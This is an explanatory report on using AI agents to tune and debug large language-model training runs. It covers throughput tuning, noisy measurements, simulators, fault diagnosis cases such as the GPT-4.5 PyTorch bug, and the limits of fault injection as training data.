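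Teams also disagree about which changes are legitimate. *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (Raina, Razaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tuning agent at the chipmaker AMD that raised the throughput of Mixtral 8×22B, a mixture-of-experts model, by 27% over AMD's published figure on 32 GPUs. But the agent's recipe used 8-bit arithmetic and the published one used 16-bit, so the gain came from lower precision as well as a better layout. On DeepSeek V3, a larger model, the agent raised projected throughput by 50% by using much bigger batches, which affect how a model learns as well as how fast it trains. Amazon's gate would have rejected both changes. Raina and colleagues do say that someone must check 8-bit recipes for convergence before production. A lab may sensibly decide that the trade is worth it, but it can't decide that from a throughput score alone.

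### Small gains and noisy timings

The same recipe runs at slightly different speeds on different days and machines. On most of Amazon's larger test models, the standard deviation was no more than 1%. If it is 1% and an agent times 30 changes that make no difference, the best result will on average look about 2% faster. Fan and colleagues therefore count a gain only if it exceeds 3% or three standard deviations, whichever is larger.

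This rule protects against false gains but also discards real gains of 1% or 2%, which are valuable on a flagship run. A 1% speedup would have saved Meta about 13 hours of its 54-day run. A team would need about 18 runs of each version to confirm a 1% gain with the same strictness, assuming a standard deviation of 1%. Timing both versions on the same machines could reduce that number.

Timing one component by itself also avoids much of the noise. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose variants of a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for further variants. In a May 2025 white paper, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up the work in a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. This made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training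 time by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the total time.

AlphaEvolve is still the clearest public case of an AI system speeding up a leading lab's training of its main models. Its setup also avoided most of the risks, because the search took place away from the live run, on a component with an exact definition of the right answer, and engineers could inspect the resulting code before they used it.

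### Speeding up jobs across many machines

In Amazon's results, the fullest evidence on whole training jobs, the gains depended greatly on how good the starting recipe was. The 164% gain on MiniMax-M2 came from a recipe that its developers had written for reinforcement learning on twice as many GPUs. That recipe kept the optimizer state in slower memory outside the GPUs, and moving it back accounted for about a third of the gain. The recipe for GLM-4.5 was meant for an older chip. Where a vendor had already tuned the recipe for the hardware in use, the agent gained 6.8% on Llama 3.1 405B and nothing on Mixtral 8×22B.

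Even after tuning, the Llama recipe reached only 422 tokens per second per GPU, while NVIDIA publishes 661 for the same model in its own software. Some of that gap came from work that Amazon's chosen framework did between training steps, which the agent could not reduce because it could change the framework's settings but not its code. The agent did beat four of NVIDIA's benchmark recipes by 7% to 26% in NVIDIA's own software, although Fan and colleagues ran only one attempt per model and did not time the winning recipes again.

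The agent also did well against in-house experts. Across nine production jobs at Amazon, its recipes were on average 1.7 times as fast per GPU as the ones the company's engineers had tuned, and they matched the loss of the old recipes over 100 steps. These results should be discounted a little, partly because Amazon developed the system on the same models. The largest gain, 3.9 times, also came partly from using half as many GPUs, so the job as a whole only doubled in speed. The speed of the whole job is what matters to a lab that wants to use all its chips for one run. And these were post-training jobs, which adapt an existing model and are usually far smaller than a flagship pretraining run.

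The system learned some wrong lessons from its own successes. It kept a catalogue of what each setting had done in past jobs. Fan and colleagues compared the catalogue with the underlying records and found that about a fifth of the lessons were wrong. One false entry kept a later attempt on GLM-4.5 from reaching the best layout. People now review each lesson before it enters the catalogue.

### What a measurement costs at full size

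A ten-minute measurement on one server with eight GPUs uses 1.3 GPU-hours. On 16,384 GPUs, it uses about 2,700. Measurements can also take longer than ten minutes. Amazon's budgets imply that each of its 14-step tests took between 12 and 29 minutes.

These measurements are short enough to use in a search. Amazon's agent needed 8 to 13 launches on the two models in the table. Thirteen ten-minute measurements would occupy Meta's cluster for a little over two hours, and a 1% speedup would save six times that. Confirming the 1% speedup with 36 careful runs would take six hours, which is worthwhile for one promising change but not for dozens of doubtful ones.

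A lab can use reinforcement learning to train an agent on small jobs and let it try a few ideas on a large one, but full-size practice takes too much compute for the agent to get much of it. Suppose a model needs 100,000 timed attempts to learn the skill, a round number chosen only for illustration. Attempts on eight GPUs each would use about 133,000 GPU-hours in total, or eight hours of Meta's cluster. Full-size attempts would use 273 million GPU-hours, about 13 times as much as the whole 54-day run.

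Practice on one server may not transfer to large jobs, because they have different bottlenecks. For example, a training step might involve 10 seconds of computation, with communication running at the same time. An agent then finds a kernel that cuts the computation to 7 seconds. On one server, where communication takes 1 second, the step drops to 7 seconds, a 43% speedup. On a large cluster, where communication takes 9.5 seconds, the step drops only to 9.5 seconds, a 5% speedup, because it still has to wait for communication to finish.

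Amazon's agent ran into this effect on 128 GPUs. It first moved some communication inside individual servers, saw no improvement, and concluded that the placement didn't matter. After other changes had made the step faster, moving that communication back across servers slowed the job by about 38%, a difference the slow baseline had hidden. Because a gain on one layout often doesn't carry over to another, the agent is instructed to retest changes that helped earlier once the layout has stopped changing.

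Rare delays also affect more steps as a job grows. If a new kernel has a one-in-a-thousand chance of running slowly on each GPU at each step, it will delay fewer than 1% of the steps in a synchronous job on eight GPUs, but practically every step on 16,384. A kernel could therefore show a clear gain in a test on one server and still slow down the largest training run.

A lab could avoid separate measurements by letting an agent adjust settings during the training run, so that every trial also contributes to training. *Rudder* (2026) presents such a system for graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections, such as social networks. Language-model agents decide which data to fetch in advance, and the system halves communication and improves training performance by 90%. Fetching the wrong data only wastes time, but changing numerical precision or kernels on a flagship run could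 do lasting damage.

### How far simulators help

An alternative that uses less compute is to predict the speed of a large job from a small one. AMD's system times the model's layers on a single server, then simulates the order in which batches pass through the pipeline and uses a model of the network to estimate communication between servers. Each trial takes about 25 GPU-minutes, while a ten-minute run on 16,384 GPUs takes more than 6,000 times as many.

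The predictions are accurate enough to be useful. Raina and colleagues predicted the throughput of DeepSeek V3 on 1,024 GPUs with an error of 4.7%, and of a Qwen3 model on 256 GPUs with an error of 1.9%. For the Mixtral recipe that their agent found, the prediction was about 10% too high.

For search, ranking the candidates correctly matters more than predicting their exact speeds. In tests of seven to nine configurations on each of three models, the configuration predicted to be fastest always was. On one model, some of the middling candidates were ranked in the wrong order, but only where their speeds were within about 9% of each other. The predictions are precise enough to find a good layout, but not to find the last few percent of speed on a run that experts have already tuned. These ranking tests also used only 32 or 64 GPUs.

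Real measurements seem to matter more than a specialised agent. When Raina and colleagues replaced the timed layers with purely calculated ones, the best recipe became much slower. Pure calculation misses effects such as chips slowing down under sustained load. By their figures, timing real kernels made a 36% difference to speed, while their specialised agent added only 10% over an ordinary coding agent with the same predictor.

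The predictor ignores network congestion. Raina and colleagues found that this hardly mattered, but in the recipes they tested at large scale, the heaviest communication stayed inside individual servers. The predictor also assumes that work in mixture-of-experts models is spread perfectly evenly. In a stress test with very uneven work, its errors reached 53% to 71% before a correction brought them below 10%. Because it predicts only speed, it can't be used to check whether a change harms learning or triggers a bug that appears only on ten thousand GPUs. A simulator can therefore shorten the list of candidates, but the best few still need a test on the real cluster.

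### Uptime makes a poorer reward

Useful output depends on goodput as well as on speed while the job is running, and goodput is harder to score. At Meta's rate of one unexpected stop every 3.1 hours, about 95% of ten-minute tests would run without one. To show with reasonable confidence that a change had cut the number of stops by a tenth, a lab would need to observe about 760 stops under the old version. That would take more than three months on a cluster the size of Meta's, and the lab would then need to run the new version for about as long.

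Recovery time is easier to measure, because engineers can break a machine on purpose and time how long the job takes to resume. Meta's team did this by killing one of the 12 copies of the model in its test on about 98,000 GPUs. An agent could use the recovery time as a score for improving recovery scripts, much as it improves kernels. When a fault is still unexplained, engineers can measure how long the cluster has been idle, but they can't score a proposed diagnosis until someone has tried the fix.

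## Why is the cause of a failing run hard to find?

Engineers often have to try a fix before they can confirm a diagnosis, because very different faults produce the same symptom. In synchronous training, the symptom also tends to show up on healthy machines. Some faults leave nothing in the logs, and others disappear when engineers try to reproduce them on a smaller cluster. These difficulties are the main technical reason some people expect this work to be automated late.

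### Four symptoms and their possible causes

Any part of the system can cause a hang, a drop in throughput, a jump in the loss, or a model that is slightly worse than expected.

| Source | Hang | Drop in throughput | Loss spike or "not a number" | Slightly worse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A GPU that never finishes a kernel | An overheating GPU that runs at a lower clock speed | One large arithmetic error | Small, occasional arithmetic errors |
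| Network | A failed link or switch | Congestion, or a link that keeps dropping out | Damaged data that passes the link's checks | Damage too small to make the loss jump |
| Libraries | A communication bug that hides a failed network card | A new version that picks a slower algorithm | A kernel that reads the wrong memory | Sums in lower precision after an upgrade |
| Model code | A process that skips an exchange the others are waiting for | Extra work that grows during the run | A division by nearly zero, or too high a learning rate | Gradients that some GPUs fail to combine |
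| Data | A file that never arrives | Slow storage | A batch of garbled text | Duplicated documents, or sources in the wrong proportions |

When a run hangs, stack traces and transfer counters show where progress stopped, but often not why. In one month, ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs hung 26 times. Wan and colleagues attribute 21 of those hangs to infrastructure, such as a fault in the software that manages the network switches, and five to user code, such as a wrong setting for reloading a checkpoint onto a different number of machines. Restarting the job helps to tell the two apart. The code or data is the likely cause if the job hangs again at the same step on different machines, while a particular machine is the likely cause if the job hangs whenever it uses that machine.

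When throughput drops, all the machines' measurements fall together, so the most useful evidence is how long each GPU computes before it starts waiting. A straggler computes for longer than the other GPUs, whereas a slower kernel lengthens the computation on every GPU from the moment it is installed. If the GPUs are mostly waiting for input, storage is the suspected cause, and the fault may lie outside the run, since NVIDIA points out that a single job can overload a storage server and slow down other jobs.

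When a loss spike or a "not a number" value appears, NVIDIA's rule is to look at where the error recurs. If it recurs at the same step and in the same process after that process has moved to another machine, the application is probably at fault. If it keeps recurring on one machine without such a pattern, the hardware is probably at fault. The rule doesn't cover software bugs that depend on timing, which can occur at any step on any machine. ByteDance has every machine run one training step of a small reference model, with fixed parameters and input, and compares the outputs bit for bit. A machine whose output differs is faulty, but a faulty machine may pass if the fault doesn't occur during the test.

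*A slightly worse model.* This is the hardest of the four, because no alarm goes off. Engineers can only compare the loss with what they expected from smaller runs. An OpenAI engineer described judging such noisy signals as "reading tea leaves", and a colleague guessed that about half of the worrying trends turn out to be harmless.

The best evidence here comes from repeating a short stretch of training exactly. Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a US research centre, maintains a modified copy of an open-source training library and merged changes from the original 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, its team runs 50 steps and checks that the loss, gradient size and peak memory use exactly match those of the previous version. If they don't, the team bisects the list of changes by testing the version at the midpoint, discarding the half that can't contain the fault, and repeating. Even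 if any of the 46 merges could contain the fault, six tests would be enough to find it. But the method only works for faults that appear every time within 50 steps, so it can't reliably find intermittent ones.

### Why the symptom appears far from the cause

Wan and colleagues give an example with 16 machines arranged as four pipelines of four. One machine at the end of a pipeline stalls while gathering data. The other three machines in its pipeline get stuck sending results to their neighbours or waiting to receive them. The remaining twelve finish their work and then wait to combine gradients. All 16 machines have stopped, though 15 of them may be healthy.

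Wrong numbers spread even faster than delays. Any sum that includes a "not a number" value is itself "not a number", so one such value on one GPU reaches all of them the next time they combine gradients. A wrong but ordinary number also goes into the shared update, so every copy of the model gets the same error and comparing the copies afterwards won't reveal it.

To trace a fault to one data-parallel group, engineers would need each group's gradients from before they are combined. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, with 128 groups and two bytes per number, that is about 100 terabytes per step, far too much to keep routinely. Even without a fault, the gradients would differ because each group processes different text.

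The cause can also come long before the failure. The optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, which carry a bad value into later steps, and a damaged parameter may do little harm until the model processes a particular kind of text. By then, the run may have restarted with different machines and code. One 1,000-GPU job at ByteDance went through 28 runs in ten days. If a job fails just after a restart that introduced a new machine and a new kernel, either could be the cause.

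ByteDance reduces this confusion by updating the code in place, without changing machines. But to avoid extra interruptions, it holds less urgent updates until the next failure, when the job has to stop anyway, which means making two changes at once.

### Corruption without an error message

An error is logged only if a check detects it. GPU memory in data centres stores extra bits that expose a flipped bit, and network links send a checksum with their data, but most arithmetic has no such check. If a defective circuit multiplies 2 by 3 and returns 6.1, the program carries on without logging an error, because 6.1 is a valid number. Undetected errors like this are called silent data corruption.

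The general way to catch such an error is to repeat the calculation on other hardware and compare the results. Repeating everything would double the cost of the run, so labs repeat only a small part, as Google does with suspicious steps. The other option is to stress-test the hardware, but these tests can miss a fault that depends on particular conditions. One GPU at ByteDance, for example, miscalculated only with a certain type of number, and not every time.

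Standard stress tests also change a run's pattern of computation and communication, and the original pattern may be what triggers the fault. So when ByteDance replays a job to look for a corrupting machine, it keeps the real run's tensor and pipeline splits and reduces only the number of layers and data-parallel copies.

### Faults that need the full cluster

Some faults are too rare to appear in a small test. Suppose a bug has a one in 10 million chance of occurring on each GPU at each step, and a step takes six seconds. The bug would appear on average about once an hour on 16,384 GPUs, but only once every 87 days on a test server with eight.

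Other faults depend on size. A signed 32-bit integer can count to about 2.1 billion, so a kernel that uses one to number the elements of an array works until the array grows beyond that. A small test model never has arrays that large. Real data can also expose faults. Wan and colleagues mention kernels that access the wrong memory because they mishandle texts of varying length.

Testing an explanation for an intermittent fault takes cluster time. If the fault strikes at random about once every 1,000 steps, a few hundred clean steps after a fix are weak evidence that the fix worked. An unfixed fault would still have a 5% chance of not striking in about 3,000 steps. At six seconds a step, a test of that length takes five hours, or about 82,000 GPU-hours on 16,384 GPUs.

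The run can still make progress during those hours if it can safely continue with the change in place. If engineers suspect corruption, they may have to discard the steps completed during the test. In either case, they can test only one explanation at a time if they want to know which change worked.

### One faulty host among 2,048

Testing each machine separately may not isolate the fault, because even a very good test flags some healthy machines. Meta's 16,384 GPUs fill 2,048 hosts of eight GPUs each. Suppose exactly one host is faulty, and a test flags a faulty host 99% of the time and a healthy one 1% of the time. Testing every host would then flag about 20 healthy ones on average, usually along with the faulty one.

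The test will flag about 20.5 of the 2,047 healthy hosts and almost certainly the faulty one, about 21 in all. For any one flagged host, the chance that it is the faulty one is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 2,047) = 4.6%

The test is good, but healthy hosts outnumber faulty ones by so much that most alarms are false.

The number of alarms also doesn't show whether the hardware is to blame. If every host were healthy and the cause were a software bug, the test would still flag about 20 hosts, typically give or take four or five by chance.

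Rerunning the test on the flagged hosts helps a great deal if the false alarms are random, because a host that fails twice then has about an 83% chance of being the faulty one. But a healthy host may fail every time for the same harmless reason, such as older firmware.

Intermittent faults make the cause much harder to find. If a test catches the faulty host only 10% of the time, that host will probably pass. A pass lowers the chance that a given host is faulty only from 1 in 2,048 to about 1 in 2,250.

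A lab can instead remove all 21 flagged hosts without working out which is faulty. ByteRobust uses this kind of fast isolation. Doing so removes about 1% of the cluster, but 21 hosts is more than the handful of warm standbys ByteDance keeps. If the cause was software, the fault remains and the run has lost 21 healthy hosts.

### The PyTorch bug in the GPT-4.5 run

OpenAI's engineers ran into most of these problems while training GPT-4.5, which the company released in February 2025. That April, OpenAI published a recorded discussion in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, questioned three of the people who built the model. Much of what follows comes from quotations in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes on the discussion.

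The run began with many unresolved issues, as OpenAI's large runs almost always do, and the team worked on them during training. Several open bugs had symptoms that seemed unrelated. One symptom was a crash that occurred only once every hundred or thousand steps. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said such a crash is very easy to dismiss, but that the team made a point of not giving up on it.

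The engineers listed possible explanations and voted on which was most likely. The correct one received the fewest votes. The fault was in the sum function of PyTorch, an open-source library that much of the field uses to build and train models. The function simply adds up the numbers in an array.

According to the Japanese website Timewell, the team had first suspected its own, more complex kernels. That was a sensible guess, because programmers all over the world use PyTorch's sum function and should already have noticed a serious bug in it, whereas only OpenAI had tested its own kernels. ByteDance's records also support suspecting one's own code first, since user code caused 41 of the 62 illegal memory accesses in its large jobs over a month.

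But OpenAI was using the function unusually. It ran most operations with its own kernels and used PyTorch's only for corner cases where speed hardly mattered. In the sum function, its data triggered a code path that most people's programs never reach, and that code accessed the wrong memory. Someone eventually found the fault by reading through the different code paths and realising that OpenAI's run was using this one.

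The bug was in a single line of code. Deciphr AI's quotations suggest that when the team corrected it, the other outstanding bugs disappeared too. A wrong memory access can easily produce such different symptoms. The job crashes if the address is outside the program's memory; otherwise the program reads a wrong number and keeps running. Investigating each symptom separately would have meant looking for several causes when there was only one.

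Engineers can also make the opposite mistake. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in Rockset, a data service that ChatGPT searches. OpenAI's engineers ruled out faulty hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They then spent days looking for a single software bug and found strong evidence against every explanation they could think of.

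The crashes had two causes, and the crashes from each seemed to rule out the other. Some came from one host whose processor calculated incorrectly. The rest came from a bug more than 18 years old in a widely used library. The bug caused a crash only if a signal from the operating system arrived during an interval of about a ten-billionth of a second.

Bronson estimates that the old bug had about a one in 100 million chance of causing a crash each time the program handled an exception (a type of error signal). A busy host produced 10,000 exceptions a second, enough to crash it about every three hours. One exception a second would mean a crash about once in three years. Several weeks of stress tests never reproduced the faulty host's error, but those crashes stopped once the engineers took the host out of service.

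### Would an agent search better?

The PyTorch bug was hard to find because there was so much code and this part of it seemed an unlikely cause. Recognising the bug took no rare insight once someone was looking at the right code. Supporters of the early view can reasonably say that this kind of search suits an agent, which can read every log and code path, including those experienced engineers would skip, without getting tired. Many copies can each pursue a different explanation, so a lab has less need to vote on which to try first.

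*Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) suggests how broad such a search can be. Lebar, a compiler engineer, had Claude run 50 agents at a time to read the source code of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler. In the part that serves AMD's GPUs, the agents reported a bug about every four minutes. Earlier that year, he spent a few weeks writing and running a conventional random-testing program with an AI model's help, and it found five bugs.

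One of the bugs the agents found could silently corrupt data. The compiler sometimes split a memory write in two when it had to happen in a single step. Lebar expects this to be harmless about 99% of the time and to damage data the rest of the time.

The search cost more than $10,000 in a few hours, which is a lot for reading code but not for a flagship run. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs costs about $33,000 an hour, so saving 20 minutes of downtime would cover the cost of the search.

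A team with a failing run needs the one bug that explains its symptoms, but agents can report many others. Lebar's agents reported hundreds of plausible bugs, some of which weren't bugs, and he had checked only about 30. Reading more logs creates the same base-rate problem as testing more hosts. If an agent checks 20 independent signals on each of 2,047 healthy hosts, and each signal looks abnormal 1% of the time, it will flag about 370 of the hosts.

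In the Rockset case, ChatGPT's explanations failed, as did the engineers' own. ChatGPT became useful when the engineers stopped studying individual crashes and had it write a script to sort a year's worth of them. The two groups were then easy to tell apart, and the crashes from the faulty host all came from one region and had a clear starting date. The engineers had decided what the script should search for, and Bronson's account doesn't show whether an agent could have made that decision itself.

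Parallel work also stops helping when a test needs the whole cluster. If 50 agents each had a different explanation for a fault that appears only at full scale, they would have to take turns testing them. At five hours per test, this could take more than ten days. If the agents could first rule out 45 of the explanations using logs, code and small replays, testing the remaining five would take about one day.

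## Can injected faults make up for scarce incident records?

An agent can learn to recognize failures from records of old incidents or from fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break a system in a known way. Injection can supply any number of labelled practice cases for crashes, dead machines and simple slowdowns. It is a much less convincing source of practice cases for the faults that still take engineers days to resolve. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained or tested an agent on injected faults in training runs and then checked it against real incidents.

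### What the public records contain

The most useful public records are engineers' logbooks, because they show what people tried and what happened next. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe in *OPT* how Meta trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 992 GPUs. They report that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and they estimate that the failures caused more than 70 automatic ones. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the full day-to-day logbook along with the model.

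An agent learning from an incident record may learn which remedy worked but not what the fault was. When the loss diverged during OPT's training, the team got the run to recover by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. The team also tried a simpler optimizer, but progress stalled and they switched back. They never established why the loss diverged. They found only that two other measurements tended to go wrong at the same time.

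BigScience, the research collaboration that trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, published its training curves during the run, along with a diary of engineering problems called the chronicles. The run used 384 GPUs for about three and a half months, and only one or two failed each week, so even a perfect diary would contain perhaps 15 to 30 hardware failures, plus a few software problems such as a deadlock in the data loader.

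*ML Engineering* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) lists six public logbooks and diaries of this kind, all from 2021 to 2023. Accounts of larger runs since then have mostly given statistics instead.

One of the largest sets of statistics comes from the Acme trace, a record of jobs on two clusters used to develop language models. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) sorts 2,575 failures from the trace into 29 types, and people checked the causes by hand. Nearly three-quarters were script errors, such as a missing file. Only 281 came from infrastructure, and 147 of those were connection errors, typically in jobs on a single GPU. None of the 29 types covers stragglers or silent data corruption, perhaps because a job can have either problem without failing.

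Averages also hide the hardest cases. For the 12 network errors in the Acme table, the median time to restart was about 7 minutes, but the mean was 592 minutes. At least one of those errors must have stopped a job for most of a day, and the table doesn't show how it differed from the others.

The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* had much richer monitoring, with 751 metrics in a system shared by five organisations. But it recorded only 17 failures in 55 days, and contractual and confidentiality restrictions prevent its operator from releasing the data.

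| Record | Incidents | Raw telemetry | Confirmed causes | Record of fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B logbook, 992 GPUs | More than 100 restarts, most of them estimated | Mostly written notes | Faulty hosts that tests flagged; divergences unexplained | Yes |
| BLOOM chronicles, 384 GPUs | Perhaps 15 to 30 GPU failures and a few software faults | Training curves | Some | Yes |
| Acme trace, two clusters | 2,575, of which 281 were infrastructure | Mainly statistics in the paper | Error types, checked by hand | Restart times and some troubleshooting notes |
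| Meta's Llama 3 run, 16,384 GPUs | 419 unexpected stops | None | Broad categories | Almost none |
| ByteDance, all jobs over three months | About 55,000 | None | Infrastructure or user code, for 92 incidents | A few case histories |
| *From Detection to Recovery*, 504 GPUs | 17 | Charts and summaries | GPU error codes for 10 failures | Results of retries |

Public bug reports, by contrast, explain what was wrong in the code but rarely include measurements from thousands of machines. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (2026) labels 300 issues by symptom, root cause and fix. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) provides a labelled set of 705 failures that users of open-source models reported.

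Public bug reports also contain a different mix of faults from large training runs. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) covers public bugs in three widely used frameworks and lists hangs as the least common symptom. But Wan and colleagues count 5,506 hangs at ByteDance, a tenth of all its incidents. An agent that learned only from bug reports would see few examples of a problem that is common in large runs.

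### What a lab has that the public doesn't

Public data on incidents are scarce, but a lab has its own logs, code history, chat messages and postmortems (written reviews of past incidents). Lack of access to private records is therefore mainly an obstacle for universities and start-ups. The companies most likely to build an agent for flagship runs already own the records it would learn from.

A lab may have many incidents but lack ones whose cause somebody has confirmed. ByteDance recorded roughly 55,000 incidents in three months, but only 148 involved "not a number" values. Its jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs had four such incidents in one month, and engineers traced three to infrastructure and one to user code.

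Fast recovery makes the shortage of incident records worse. When a script evicts eight machines and restarts the job, the run continues, but nobody learns what was wrong unless someone tests those machines later. Repeated failures on the same machines also make a collection of records look larger than it is. For example, all 37 numerical incidents in Meta's newer job came from seven machines.

OpenAI's two internal tests of diagnosis contain only 20 and 41 cases, which suggests that well-documented hard cases are few even inside a leading lab. But a test case needs a clear answer and complete evidence, so OpenAI may have left out many incidents that would still be useful for training.

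Small tests also give imprecise results. If an agent succeeds half the time, a test of 41 cases has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and a test of 20 cases about 22. A lab that trained an agent on injected faults would have trouble using so few real cases to confirm a moderate improvement.

### How often a rare fault appears

Consider a class of fault that makes up 0.5% of incidents. In a record of 419, the number that Meta published for Llama 3, the expected count is

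419 × 0.005 = 2.1

and the chance that the class never appears is

0.995^419 = 12%

Such a fault class has a further 26% chance of appearing exactly once in the record. If 40 such classes together cause a fifth of all incidents, about five will be missing from the record and another ten will appear only once. An agent trained on that record would probably meet some faults for the first time on the next run.

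Collecting more data helps, but slowly. A lab needs about 3,100 incidents to have a 95% chance of getting at least ten examples of one such class. That would take more than 13 months of continuous training at Meta's rate of one unexpected stop every 3.1 hours. A lab with several large clusters could collect them faster, although its clusters may not all have the same faults.

Fault injection removes the limit set by scarce incident records, because engineers choose how often each fault occurs. A ten-minute case on 16 GPUs uses 2.7 GPU-hours, so 10,000 cases would use about 27,000 GPU-hours. The Llama 3 cluster provides that much in less than two hours.

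### How engineers make a fault

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a careful procedure for injecting faults into applications built from AI agents, rather than into training runs. The procedure runs the same input with and without the fault, records both runs, and checks that the fault left a distinguishing signal. It then removes every marker that would reveal the answer, shows the remaining record to whoever must diagnose the fault, and uses a program to compare the diagnosis with the stored answer.

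That last comparison is the main reason to train models on injected faults. Engineers know in advance which fault they injected, so training on diagnosis can use a verifiable reward, much as training on kernel writing does.

Engineers have several ways to make the fault itself, and each is good at imitating different failures.

| Method | Can imitate | Cannot imitate well |
|---|---|---|
| Kill or freeze a process | A crash, a dead machine, a simple hang | The unusual sequence of events that makes one process fall out of step |
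| Slow down a chip or link | An overheating GPU, a congested link | Congestion that arises only from a full cluster's traffic |
| Corrupt a value | One wrong result in a chosen place | A defective circuit that errs only with certain data |
| Plant a code bug | A known bug, exactly | A bug nobody has thought of |
| Replay recorded telemetry | The symptoms of a real incident | The result of a test nobody ran at the time |

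*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) presents a tool that finds faulty GPUs by comparing them with others doing equivalent work. To test it, Wang froze processes, delayed their input, and made some describe a shared communication step differently from their peers. All 150 test launches passed. But Wang cites an analysis by PyTorch's developers, who found that almost all communication timeouts happen because processes are no longer carrying out matching operations. Freezing a process reproduces the stall but not how the program got there, and engineers often have to fix the program.

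Some tests slow a GPU down on purpose. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) halves a GPU's power limit, from 300 to 150 watts, in a system that serves a language model to users. Wang delayed one GPU's part of a calculation by 250 milliseconds, when a normal replay of that calculation took less than 1.6 milliseconds. His tool found the right GPU in all three test configurations, but a delay that large should be easy to detect. In a real training run, a slow GPU may be only a few per cent slower than its peers, and only some of the time.

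Some injected faults corrupt values. The tool in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) flips one bit of an instruction's result when the GPU reaches a chosen instruction in a chosen kernel. Wang altered outputs and parameters directly. His tool located all 344 of these errors, including 64 that were nearly invisible, and raised no false alarms in 30 fault-free runs. Wang's tests show that comparing replicas works once an error occurs during a replay. They can't show how often a real defect, such as the intermittent one at ByteDance, would produce an error then.

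Planting old code bugs is probably the most realistic method, because engineers can undo a fix and run the actual faulty code. Public collections of labelled bugs supply plenty of material. However, a model's training data may include a public bug and its fix, in which case a correct diagnosis may only show memorization. The practice job must also reproduce the conditions that triggered the bug. The PyTorch fault in the GPT-4.5 run would not have appeared in any practice job whose data never reached the faulty code.

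A lab can replay telemetry from a real incident by saving the logs and measurements and giving them to an agent as they stood when the alarm went off. This uses almost no GPU time and involves no invented fault. But the agent can only read what the monitoring recorded. It can't, for example, swap two machines to see whether the error moves. Replay also requires a real incident, so it lets a lab reuse its few hard cases but doesn't add new ones.

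### Where injected faults are too easy

Most of these experiments run on a handful of machines, and some faults appear only on many more. *From Detection to Recovery* reports a storage bottleneck that occurred with 60 nodes but not in tests with two to four. Engineers could now imitate it on four nodes by slowing the storage down, but before the 60-node run, nobody would have known to add it to a practice set.

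Procedures for injecting faults can also filter out the hard cases. Checking that every fault leaves a distinguishing signal makes a benchmark fair, but it can exclude the faults on which engineers lose the most time, those whose signal is faint or missing from the records. *Beyond Microservices* also injects one fault at a time, which is standard practice because it makes the cause of each symptom clear. But real faults can overlap, as the two causes of the Rockset crashes did.

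Practising on equal numbers of each fault can also distort an agent's guesses. Suppose a symptom fits two faults equally well, but one causes 20% of real incidents and the other 0.5%. The common fault is then 40 times as likely. An agent that had practised this way would treat the two as equally likely and would often send engineers to look for the rare one.

A lab can correct this by giving the agent the real frequencies separately, which keeps the extra practice on rare faults. Even a bare table of counts like Meta's is useful, though it can't provide a frequency for a fault that has never occurred.

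### The missing test of transfer

The studies that come closest to testing transfer from injected to real faults each leave out a necessary part of the test. Wang used 16 GPUs and, in his training-job tests, injected the faults into one of two chosen processes. He warns that the results don't show what share of physical failures his tool would find. The tool is also a conventional program, so the tests provide little evidence about whether an agent can learn from injected faults. Meta's test on deliberately caused hangs has the same limits.

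There is more work on agents that diagnose faults in microservices, the small programs that make up many web services. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analyses 5,000 of their diagnosis attempts and uses the agents' typical mistakes to build a tool that corrects them. On two other benchmarks, the tool raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. So lessons from one set of test faults can carry over to another, but the study leaves production incidents to future work.

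*SIGMA* (2025) describes a way to learn from real faults rather than injected ones. Agents on a live training cluster compare each node with its peers and propose which one is faulty. The system treats the diagnosis as unverified until events on the cluster confirm it, and can then create new detection rules. Daily operations therefore produce labelled cases, but only as fast as real faults occur.

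Companies have begun to sell practice environments for AI agents. ZenML's *Multi-Node Sandboxing and High-Fidelity Simulation Environments for Training Infrastructure-Capable AI Agents* (2026) summarises a pitch by one of them, Emulated, which builds simulated software companies with clusters, tickets and postmortems. Its founders argue that agents are weak at infrastructure work mainly because they lack suitable training data. They also say that setting up a realistic cloud service can take hours, and that the simulations still differ from reality because some problems appear only with live traffic and at certain scales. The pitch is evidence that someone expects labs to pay for such environments, but it includes no results showing that agents trained in them do better on real systems.

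To test this properly, a lab would train an agent on injected faults and then have it diagnose real incidents that happened after the training and whose causes engineers had confirmed. The same model without that training would need to diagnose the same incidents, since a general-purpose model may already get many of them right. The lab would also need to score each class of fault separately, because success on dead network cards could hide failure on silent corruption. A lab could run this test on its private records, and one may already have done so without publishing the result.

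Supporters of the early view can argue that an agent doesn't need to have seen the exact fault before. Practice on thousands of injected faults might teach it general habits, such as comparing a suspect machine with its peers or changing one thing at a time. This is plausible, and in the GPT-4.5 case such habits would have helped more than a list of known bugs. Each fault that engineers solve can also be added to the next practice set, if someone records its cause.

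## How much of the engineers' knowledge is unwritten?

Much of what experienced engineers know is unwritten, and incident records and practice cases help only with what somebody has recorded. When knowledge about running a cluster is unwritten, the most likely reason is usually that nobody bothered to write it down, and an agent inside the lab could probably recover a good part of it. Judgement about a live run is harder to pass on, because it depends on a few people's experience and on what their lab is willing to accept.

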